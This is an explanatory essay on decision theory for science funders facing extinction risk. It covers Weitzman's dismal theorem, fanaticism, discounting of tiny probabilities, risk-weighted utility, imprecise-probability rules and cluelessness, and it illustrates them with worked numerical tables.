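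The future might also be bad. Settlers could take wild animals, and their suffering, to other planets, or people could build vast numbers of sentient programs as tools without noticing that the programs suffer. Suppose a funder assigns a 60% chance to a good future and 40% to an equally bad one. The expected value is a fifth of the good future's value, so the good future would have to be worth 9,000 world-years before faster science stopped being worth the extinction risk. If the bad future's chance is above 50%, the model counts extinction as a gain. Some people hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, which would make a much smaller chance of a bad future decisive. The main reason for optimism is that people will deliberately try to create good lives, while hardly anyone will try to create misery on a large scale.

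### The dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) presents Weitzman's better-known result, in which two ordinary assumptions together produce an infinite expected loss.

An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In the utility functions that economists commonly use, its value rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. If the curvature γ is 2, halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them.

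The other is about ignorance. If economists knew how widely future consumption might vary, they could describe it with a bell curve, whose tails are so thin that extreme losses hardly matter. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, so they must average over many bell curves, and the widest ones fatten the tails of the average. More data helps, but no finite amount makes the tails as thin as a bell curve's.

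A simple example shows how the two combine. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that consumption halves, and each further halving is half as likely as the last. (Weitzman's tails are fatter still.)

| Number of halvings | Probability | Value of an extra dollar (today = 1) | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 1 in 16,000 | 1,024 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 1 in 512,000 | 1 million | 2 |
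| 20 | 1 in 524 million | 1.1 trillion | 2,100 |

The last column doubles with every row in the full list, so its sum has no limit. By this calculation, people today should give up almost anything to guarantee the future one extra dollar. With a bell curve that gives the same chance of one halving, the chance of two would be about 3 in 10 billion, and the column's entries would shrink toward zero. Weitzman avoids an infinite result by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid death, but the answer then depends on the minimum chosen.

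Nordhaus (2010) accepts that cost-benefit analysis fails under these conditions but considers the conditions very limited. Nordhaus mainly objected to the assumption that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. This implies that a society would pay any price to avoid the tiniest chance of destitution, but no society behaves that way towards asteroids. Robert Pindyck added that if the value of a dollar has a ceiling, the expected loss is finite, and a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. Pindyck also noted that several catastrophes could have fat tails, and a society can't spend its whole income on each of them.

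The table supports these objections. Twenty halvings would reduce an income of $50,000 a year to five cents, and a person would die well before their income fell that far. A utility function fitted to everyday choices about saving and insurance is not reliable at such an income. Weitzman (2011) replied, in a symposium with Nordhaus and Pindyck, that the basic ideas mattered far more than the technicalities. That is a fair reply for climate policy, where a large finite loss could still dominate the decision, but it means giving up the claim that the expected loss is infinite.

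The theorem in its original form doesn't apply to Clancy's extinction model. The model assigns a dead person a value of zero, so the loss from extinction equals the value of the future. But the expected value of the future can still be infinite. Suppose a funder thinks the long-run yearly risk of extinction could equally well be any number between 0 and 1%. Risks between 0.1% and 1% contribute about 230 years to the expected length of the future. Risks between 0.01% and 0.1% are a tenth as likely but contribute another 230, and so does every tenfold step below that, so the total is infinite. This infinity is fairly easy to contain, because ignoring risks below one in a trillion brings the total down to 2,300 years. It is much harder to contain if longer futures also hold many more people, as in the galaxy example.

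### The case for fanaticism

In Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue "Pascal's Mugging", an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for the ten livres in his wallet and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal doesn't believe him but can't call the promise impossible, and the mugger can always promise more. If value has no upper limit, paying eventually has the higher expected value. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*, the view that a large enough payoff, however improbable, outweighs any certain modest good. Pascal can resist if each tenfold increase in the promise makes it more than ten times less believable, but his credences don't have to fall that fast.

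Most people take the mugging as proof that something has gone wrong. Wilkinson (*In Defense of Fanaticism*, 2022) distrusts that reaction because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

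Wilkinson's step-by-step argument starts with saving one life for certain. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better. Lowering the probability by another ten-thousandth of a percent to save vastly more lives also seems better, and so on. After about 14 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, yet every trade seemed like an improvement. Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism has to refuse one of them. Wilkinson concedes that a reader might do that without much embarrassment, and so relies more on other arguments.

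The strongest of these is about things the chooser cannot affect. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives a version that works with small numbers. One option, Safe, saves one life for certain, and the other, Risky, has a 40% chance of saving three. Chance also decides how many happy lives there are on a planet hundreds of light-years away.

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
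| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Risky plus planet | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If we count the distant planet, Risky has a 70% chance of a total of at least two lives, against 60% for Safe, and a 40% chance of three, against 30%. Risky is at least as likely as Safe to reach every total, so it is better. If the planet is irrelevant to the choice, Risky must also be better without it. The same construction works for any probability *p*, provided that Risky saves more than 1/*p* lives. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a million and one people is then better than saving one person for certain.

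Kosonen also shows the argument's weak point. The principle that distant events are irrelevant sounds just as plausible for gambles with infinitely many outcomes, but in those cases it contradicts the principle that a gamble is better if it is more likely to reach each total. At least one of the two principles must therefore be restricted, and a critic may wonder whether the restricted one can be trusted in the finite case.

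### Three unattractive options

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the difficulty goes well beyond expected value. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and slightly lowers the probability. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, because the final ticket, though good for 10^50,000 years, had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

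Any theory of such choices must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, every trade is worth making and the last ticket is better than the first. Under a timid theory, there is at least one trade where nothing the devil adds to the prize can make up for even a slight fall in probability. Under a non-transitive theory, each trade is worth making, but the last ticket is not better than the first.

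Recklessness gets worse when infinite payoffs are possible. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good that is certain. A reckless funder who thought there was any chance of civilisation lasting for ever would have to ignore income and health and consider only how science affected that chance.

The simplest way to be timid is to cap how much value the future can have. A funder who set the cap at 1,500 world-years would approve faster science on Clancy's probabilities, and the prospect of a vast future across the galaxy could not change that decision. But the cap applies to total value, wherever it lies. If civilisations elsewhere had already brought the universe close to the cap, human extinction would hardly matter, so the funder would need to know about life in other galaxies before deciding on grants.

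In response to the trilemma, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that if decision theory leads to paradox when values are huge, people can do without it in those cases, as they did for most of history. This is reasonable advice about the devil's tickets, but it helps less with science because the funder must still say where "huge" begins. The verdict changes between futures of 1,000 and 10,000 world-years, and both are no longer than the time since the first farms.

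### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. The naturalist Buffon later set the cut-off at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, a risk most such men ignored. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. The philosopher Bradley Monton, a modern defender of the idea, considers the threshold "subjective within reason", according to an online *Summary* of a paper by Kosonen.

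Monton mainly argues that people live only once, and nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-trillion gamble to succeed. Wilkinson replies that this suits selfish choices better than moral ones, since many people's decisions together determine how the world goes. Repetition also weakens Monton's argument when the gamble risks a loss, because a civilisation that keeps accepting small chances of extinction will eventually go extinct.

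Nicholas Smith instead argues that because people can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, any workable rule must allow a margin of error, and a probability within that margin of zero may count as zero. Wilkinson objects that the same tolerance would apply to the rule's cut-off, so people who may ignore anything below it may also ignore anything below twice that level, then three times, and eventually everything. Smith prefers a version that sets the cut-off below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever there are finitely many outcomes. Clancy's tree has only four branches, so that version would keep the extinction term.

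Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that what a fixed cut-off excludes also depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. The experts' extinction risk of 1 in 4,375 a year is above Buffon's threshold. The risk for each month is about 1 in 52,500, which is below it, so a funder could ignore every month's risk and therefore the whole year's. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that any procedure for deciding which small-probability outcomes to keep will either bring back fanatical verdicts or make preferences cyclical.

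Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, adds that people who use a cut-off will accept trades that leave them worse off. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 10,000 and a lottery ticket has exactly that chance of winning a very valuable prize. A second ticket is identical except for a one-in-a-million chance that a clerk loses it. Its chance of winning falls just below the cut-off, so its owner considers it worthless and will pay a substantial fee to exchange it for the first. The seller keeps the fee and has almost certainly given nothing in return. Such trades are possible because using a cut-off violates Continuity and Independence, two conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and Kosonen finds no plausible way to avoid the Independence version. The objection is serious but not decisive, because Kosonen's essay on fanaticism counts money pumps among the arguments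 against that view too.

### Where a cut-off would fall in the science case

Several different probabilities describe the danger from faster science, and they lie on both sides of the historical thresholds.

| Probability | Size | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that the experts are right and science only hastens the danger | 1 in 16 | Counts | Counts |
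| Extinction over a 50-year time of perils, on the experts' figures | 1 in 90 | Counts | Counts |
| Extinction in one year of perils, on the experts' figures | 1 in 4,375 | Counts | Counts |
| The 1-in-16 credence times that yearly risk | 1 in 70,000 | Ignored | Counts |
| Extinction in one year of perils, on the superforecasters' figures | 1 in 625,000 | Ignored | Ignored |
| A tenth of the 1-in-70,000 risk, for a programme that makes science 10% more productive for a year | 1 in 700,000 | Ignored | Ignored |

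If the cut-off excludes extinction from the calculation, faster science is worthwhile under either group's forecasts, however much the future is worth. The choice of row therefore matters more than the choice between Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs.

The bottom row is the most plausible description of what a single funder changes. But a cut-off that let one funder ignore a risk that small would let every other funder do the same, and the negligible risks from a thousand programmes could add up to a large one. Pruss (2022) proposes applying the cut-off to whole policies instead of single decisions, so that small chances are no longer negligible if they come up often enough. Kosonen makes a related point, according to the *Summary*. If an asteroid is approaching and each of many cheap defences has only a tiny chance of stopping it, ignoring tiny chances means launching none of them, even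 though launching them all would almost certainly work.

A commenter on the *Summary* objects that someone who cares only about outcomes should compare the options they have, and what everyone could do together is not among them. This is a good objection to including other people's grants, but it does not apply to one foundation's own programme over several decades, because the foundation can adopt or reject that programme as a single policy. Twenty years of a programme that makes science 10% more productive would add two extra years of science. The risk in the bad scenario, weighted by that scenario's probability, would be about 1 in 35,000, still below Buffon's threshold but well above Condorcet's.

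A more careful kind of cut-off, which Beckstead and Thomas call *tail discounting*, orders outcomes from worst to best and ignores an outcome only if the chance of something at least as good, or at least as bad, is tiny. This excludes the one-in-a-trillion galaxy but keeps extinction, because a one-in-four credence in the experts' figures already gives extinction a chance of about 0.3% during the perils. Kosonen gives another reason for keeping extinction, which is that it isn't at the bottom of the range, since there is an appreciable chance of a future that is worse.

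This is the most sensible of the proposals for the science case, since it discards the speculation and keeps the danger that the forecasters estimated. It is still vulnerable to the money pump and, like every timid view, makes the choice depend on value elsewhere in the universe.

### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Some people would refuse a small chance of extinction simply because they are cautious. Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* allows for this without changing how good or bad the outcomes are. It orders the outcomes from worst to best and adjusts their probabilities with a risk function *r*:

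REU = Σ [r(P≥x) − r(P>x)] × u(x)

Here P≥x is the chance of an outcome at least as good as *x*, P>x is the chance of a better one, and u(x) is the utility of *x*. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which gives good outcomes less weight than their probability and bad ones more.

That function gives a small probability *q* of the worst outcome a weight of 1 − (1 − q)², or about 2*q*. If extinction is the worst outcome and the gains from science are certain, this weighting roughly doubles the extinction penalty and halves the break-even worth of the future, from 1,800 to about 900 world-years. This moderate change is smaller than the effect of dropping Clancy's two halvings.

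Caution does not get rid of fanaticism either. A chance *p* of a prize worth *u* now scores p² × u, so a one-in-a-million chance beats a certain good only if the prize is worth more than a trillion times as much, instead of a million times. Beckstead and Thomas note that the score is still unbounded unless utility is bounded.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has pointed out that caution can also count against preserving humanity. Suppose survival leads to a future worth 1,000 world-years with a probability of 70%, and to an equally bad one with a probability of 30%. Its expected value is 700 − 300 = +400, so survival is better than extinction, which scores zero. With r(p) = p², survival scores

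−1,000 + 0.7² × 2,000 = −20

and extinction comes out ahead. The worst outcome is now a long miserable future, and the cautious rule pays to avoid it. At a 25% chance of misery the score would be +125, and preserving humanity would win again.

The safer choice for a cautious funder therefore depends on how likely the bad futures are. Slowing science is safer if they are so unlikely that extinction is the main thing to fear, but speeding it up may be safer if they are not. Many readers will conclude from Pettigrew's result that something is wrong with adding up welfare across the whole future, or with judging acts only by their consequences. Pettigrew is undecided about which conclusion to draw.

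## Deciding when the probabilities are imprecise

Capping the value of the future, ignoring small risks and giving extra weight to bad outcomes all require someone to supply a probability. Clancy's 6% assumes a 25% chance that the experts are right. A reader who put that chance at 10% or 50% would get 2.5% or 12.5%, and neither estimate would be unreasonable. Clancy admits the figure is imprecise and recommends a policy that does not depend on it.

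### Speed and safety as separate goals

Clancy contrasts the economic model with models of physical systems, which people trust because strong evidence shows they predict well. A model of extinction has no such record, so Clancy treats it more like a thought experiment. It can be used to check whether a person's judgements are consistent, but it isn't reliable far from historical experience. Clancy concludes that extinction could matter a great deal, but that there is only weak evidence that faster science makes it much more likely.

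Clancy therefore advises metascience funders to treat faster science and safer technology as separate goals, pursue both, and put more weight on speed. When judging a grant to speed up science, funders could usually ignore its effect on the risk of biological catastrophe. The exceptions are fields where the danger is unusually obvious, such as gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities. Clancy compares this to climate policy, where a government can cut taxes to raise growth and subsidise renewable energy to cut emissions, rather than slowing growth to cut them. Economists generally prefer to address separate market failures with separate policies, though Clancy notes that this works only if those policies exist.

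The climate example works because clean energy reduces the harm that growth does. Safety grants help in the same way only if they make the extra year of danger less deadly. If better defences halved the yearly extinction risk, they would also halve the penalty on faster science and raise the break-even worth of the future from 1,800 to about 3,600 world-years. But a grant that reduces an unrelated danger, such as nuclear war, can't justify a bad science grant, because the funder would do better to make the safety grant alone.

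A funder with a limited budget also has to choose between faster science and safety. A programme that makes science 10% more productive for a year adds a tenth of a year of science. If the future is worth 1,000 world-years, Clancy's probabilities imply a net gain of a little under half a day of life for everyone. A safety programme with the same budget would do as much good if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 800,000. Some measures, such as a law admitting more skilled immigrants, have no safer version. Clancy's advice is sensible when the two goals draw on different money and people, but it doesn't settle whether a funder should back a measure that speeds up everything.

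### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

Another response to false precision is to represent a belief with a range or set of probabilities, called an *imprecise probability*, instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of the set as a committee that represents one person's beliefs. Each member has a precise probability for everything and updates it on new evidence in the usual way.

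Probability estimates can differ widely even when data are plentiful. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, entered the details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators and got ten-year risks of heart disease from 25% to 53%. They argue that someone who picks one of these estimates arbitrarily has no good reason to base an important decision on it.

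Many people act as if they have no single probability in mind. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single probability of blue fits both choices. Both make sense for someone who thinks the chance of blue could be anything from zero to two-thirds and prefers bets with known odds. Some later experiments found this pattern less often than earlier ones had.

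### Five rules for one decision

Suppose a funder accepts the rest of Clancy's tree but thinks the chance that the experts are right could be anything from 10% to 50%. The break-even value of the future then falls from about 4,000 world-years at 10% to about 900 at 50%. The table gives the net effect of a year of science, in days of life for everyone alive, with refusal counted as zero.

| Worth of the future (world-years) | If the experts' chance is 10% | If the experts' chance is 50% |
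|---|---|---|
| 500 | +9 | +4 |
| 2,000 | +5 | −12 |
| 50,000 | −120 | −530 |

In the formulas below, P is the set of probabilities, *p* is one member of it, and E_p[u(a)] is the expected utility of option *a* under *p*.

*Maximin expected utility* scores each option by its worst expected value and picks the highest score:

score(a) = min E_p[u(a)] over all p in P

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility* derives this rule from a weaker form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence condition, which applies only when the part that two gambles share is a sure outcome. It also assumes that people never consider a mixture of two equally good gambles worse than either one alone, because each gamble can hedge against the other. Under this rule, the funder refuses at 2,000 world-years because the worst case is a loss of 12 days.

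*Maximality*, which the statistician Peter Walley defended, rejects option *a* only if some other option *b* is better according to every probability in the set:

E_p[u(b)] > E_p[u(a)] for every p in P

At 2,000 world-years, neither approving nor refusing is better throughout the range, so the funder may do either.

*E-admissibility*, which is associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, keeps an option only if it is the best one, or ties for best, according to at least one probability:

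E_p[u(a)] ≥ E_p[u(b)] for every b, for some p in P

With only two options, E-admissibility permits the same choices as maximality, but the two rules can differ when there is a third. Suppose the funder could also run a half-sized programme with some extra overheads. Maximality permits this option because no single alternative is better across the whole range of probabilities. E-admissibility rules it out because, at every probability in the range, either the full programme or refusing is better.

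Maximin can even choose an option that is not the best under any of the probabilities considered. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example with six options and a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Maximin selects the option that pays 2.35 however the coin lands. For every chance of heads in that range, at least one other option has an expected payoff of at least 2.4, but which one depends on the chance of heads.

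The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested mixing the worst and best cases, with a weight α for pessimism:

score(a) = α × min E_p[u(a)] + (1 − α) × max E_p[u(a)]

At 2,000 world-years, the funder approves if α is below about 31%.

The *smooth ambiguity* rule of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, uses every probability in the set and gives each a weight μ(p), the person's credence that it is the right one:

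score(a) = Σ μ(p) × φ(E_p[u(a)])

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected value. If φ flattens as its input rises, low expected values count for more than high ones, so the person avoids options whose expected value is uncertain. Suppose the funder gives 80% credence to the 10% figure and 20% to the 50% figure. At 2,000 world-years, a year of science is then worth about 2 days on average, so the funder would approve it. With φ(x) = −e^(−x/10), where x is in days, the year of science is as bad as a certain loss of 1.3 days, so the funder would reject it. With the milder φ(x) = −e^(−x/20), the funder would approve it.

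*Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives this rule a firmer foundation for people who believe that data could reveal the true probabilities. That is a strong assumption about extinction, because 3,000 years without extinction would only double the odds in favour of the superforecasters' estimate.

| Rule | Future worth 500 | Future worth 2,000 | Future worth 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
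| Maximin | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Maximality | Approve | Either | Refuse |
| E-admissibility | Approve | Either | Refuse |
| Hurwicz | Approve | Approve if α is below 31% | Refuse |
| Smooth ambiguity | Approve | Depends on μ and φ | Refuse |

The rules disagree only if the future is worth between about 900 and 4,000 world-years. But most funders are even less sure of the future's worth than they are of the forecasters. If it could be worth anywhere from 500 to 50,000 world-years, maximality and E-admissibility allow either choice, and maximin, the cautious rule, gives opposite answers depending on how the funder measures outcomes. If the funder measures changes relative to refusing, the worst case is a loss of 530 days when the future is worth 50,000, so the funder refuses. If the funder measures total welfare, the worst case is a future worth only 500, where there is the least welfare,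 and the funder approves because faster science is worthwhile in that case.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person would never have imprecise probabilities. Suppose someone offers you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one right after the other. With bet A, you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't. With bet B, you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both.

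Suppose your probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A has an expected loss of $5 at the top of the range, and Bet B has an expected loss of $7.50 at the bottom. If you judge each bet separately, maximality and E-admissibility let you refuse both, and maximin requires you to. You could avoid this by always using the midpoint, 45%, but then your maximum price for a ticket worth $100 if it rains would be exactly $45. Elga objects that if the evidence can't justify an exact probability, it can't justify an exact price either. The same objection applies to Hurwicz's rule in the science case, where an α of 50% leads to the same decision as a precise 30% credence in the experts.

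According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics found an imprecise rule that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged it in an erratum. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They think a rule need only permit the sensible sequence, and they point out that the stricter rule has odd consequences in other cases. You can also avoid refusing both bets by choosing a plan for both before the first one. Refusing both is then worse than accepting both at every probability, so maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reject it.

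Foundations that judge grants one at a time can make the same mistake. Suppose the future is worth 2,000 world-years. A year of science then gains 5 days if the experts' chance is 10% and loses 12 if it is 50%. Suppose a safety programme loses 4 days at 10%, because the money would have done more good elsewhere, and gains 14 at 50%. A cautious funder would reject each grant on its own, but together they gain between one and two days at any chance in that range. This is a better argument for Clancy's two goals than the comparison with climate policy, but it requires funders to consider how the two grants interact, which Clancy says they can mostly ignore.

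### Cluelessness

Permissive rules also face the opposite complaint, that they forbid almost nothing. The philosopher Jon Williamson objected that imprecise probabilities lead to paralysis, since wide enough ranges make most options impossible to compare. Defenders reply that the evidence really does leave some options impossible to compare, and that the theory is meant to represent this. The economist Truman Bewley suggested keeping the status quo unless an alternative is better at every probability in the range. But that makes the decision depend on history. At 2,000 world-years, a foundation that has never funded metascience would not start, while one that already funds it would continue.

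The complaint becomes more serious when the far future is at stake. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two ways of being clueless about an action's long-run effects. Helping someone across a road may change who is born centuries later, but there is no reason to expect this to turn out better or worse than not helping, so these effects cancel. In other cases there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Faster science is one of these cases because it could hasten both engineered viruses and the defences against them.

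The philosopher Andreas Mogensen combined this problem with maximality. He argued that if long-run effects outweigh everything else and credences about them are imprecise enough, an impartial donor has no reason to prefer a charity that prevents malaria to one that grants wishes to sick children.

Anthony DiGiovanni extends the argument to consequences that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we can't even conceive of many of the futures that matter, so we can't compare the expected value of any two strategies. He restated the argument in *Cluelessness* (2026) as three premises:

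- An impartial altruist may prefer one action to another only if they can expect that an idealised version of themselves would find its total consequences better.
- They can't expect this if their understanding of the consequences is too coarse.
- Their understanding is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. People can still be guided by honesty, compassion and other values that don't require adding up every consequence, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

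This is an argument against Clancy's assumption that, extinction aside, faster science makes no difference to life after the present regime. People usually leave out unforeseen effects because nobody knows whether they would be good or bad. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing this is different from having reason to think the good and bad effects are equal. Discovering one new consequence should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, and there is no reason for the balance to stay exactly even.

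DiGiovanni attributes to Richard Ngo the objection that people also have incomplete models in everyday decisions, where they plainly aren't clueless. He answers that our understanding is too coarse to compare options when the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, which is rarely the case in everyday decisions. A commenter on *Cluelessness* rejects the whole argument and sides with Elga in favor of precise credences, which always produce a ranking.

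DiGiovanni's argument is strongest against claims about the total value of the cosmos, and much weaker against a funder who counts only the next century or two. That funder can still use Clancy's estimates of income, health and deaths, which favour faster science. But by ignoring what happens later, the funder gives up the reason for worrying so much about extinction.

Planners can also reduce the number of unforeseen dangers. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think that probabilities lose much of their meaning for risks from advanced AI because nobody can list the possible events. They propose that some teams write detailed stories of disasters and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked them to estimate their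 losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. Such stories can't cover everything, but they identify some dangers that people would otherwise not have imagined, even if the probabilities remain uncertain.

### Shrinking uncertain estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed another remedy in a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He argued that an estimate should be combined with a *prior*, which is what one would have expected before making it, and that a less reliable estimate should count for less. If bell curves describe both the prior and the estimate's error, the adjusted value is

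(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

where *m* is the prior's average, *s* is its spread, *x* is the new estimate and *e* is the typical size of the error in it.

Suppose a funder expects, from the history of science, that another year of science is worth 10 days of life for everyone, give or take 5. If the future is worth 10,000 world-years, Clancy's tree puts the value at −46 days. If the typical error is twice the size of the estimate, or 92 days, the adjusted value is +9.8 days and the funder approves. If the future is worth 50,000 world-years, the estimate falls to −273 days with an error of 546, and the adjusted value rises to almost exactly 10. The more alarming estimate moves the funder less because its error is also larger. This also explains why Pascal need not pay the mugger, and it is close to a formal version of Clancy's reluctance to trust a model far from experience.

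The weakness of Karnofsky's method is the prior. If its spread is 50 days instead of 5, the adjusted value at 10,000 world-years is −2.8 days and the funder refuses. The spread of 5 comes from the record of a civilisation that survived, which can't include an extinction. With a bell curve that narrow, a loss of 46 days is 11 spreads from the average, so the prior practically rules out the catastrophe before anyone looks at the forecasts. The method works well for charities, where a funder can compare a new programme with hundreds of old ones, but no such comparison exists for technologies that could end civilisation. People who can't agree on a spread have a set of priors, so they still need one of the rules for imprecise probabilities.

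### What imprecise numbers can still do

A funder can report the whole range of break-even values, here about 900 to 4,000 world-years, without choosing a rule. The range is more informative than a single value of 1,800 because readers can see whether the dispute about forecasters affects their own decision.

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter, but it can mislead if the analyst changes only one at a time. Varying the credences across their range changes the break-even by a factor of nearly five, and so does switching from the realistic health model to the simple one. If both are in doubt, the break-even could be anywhere from about 900 to about 20,000 world-years.

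A funder with imprecise probabilities can also work out whether it is worth learning more. Suppose the future is worth 2,000 world-years and the funder could find out which group of forecasters is right before deciding. If the superforecasters were right, the funder would approve the grant and gain about 10 days of life for everyone. If the experts were right, the funder would refuse. Finding out first is worth between 3 and 8 days more for everyone alive than deciding now, depending on where in the range the funder's credence lies. All the members of the imaginary committee would therefore fund the research, even though they disagree about the grant.

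Weaker evidence could also settle the decision. Faster science breaks even at 22%. The whole range would fall below that after a finding that is 3.5 times as likely if the superforecasters are right as if the experts are right, and would rise above it after a finding that is 2.6 times as likely if the experts are right as if the superforecasters are right.

Learning can also widen a range of probabilities. Suppose you know nothing about some claim. Someone who knows whether it is true hides the markings on a fair coin, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. The coin is tossed and lands with the claim showing. It landed heads only if the claim is true, so your probability of heads, which was exactly 50%, now ranges from 0 to 100%. Philosophers call this *dilation*. With precise probabilities, free information never makes a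 decision worse in expectation. Because of dilation, this result holds only partly for imprecise probabilities.

A range can also be too wide to learn from. If the experts' chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, no amount of ordinary evidence will narrow that range, because the committee members who start out certain, or almost certain, will not move far enough. A funder who wants research to help with the decision has to rule out the extremes first.
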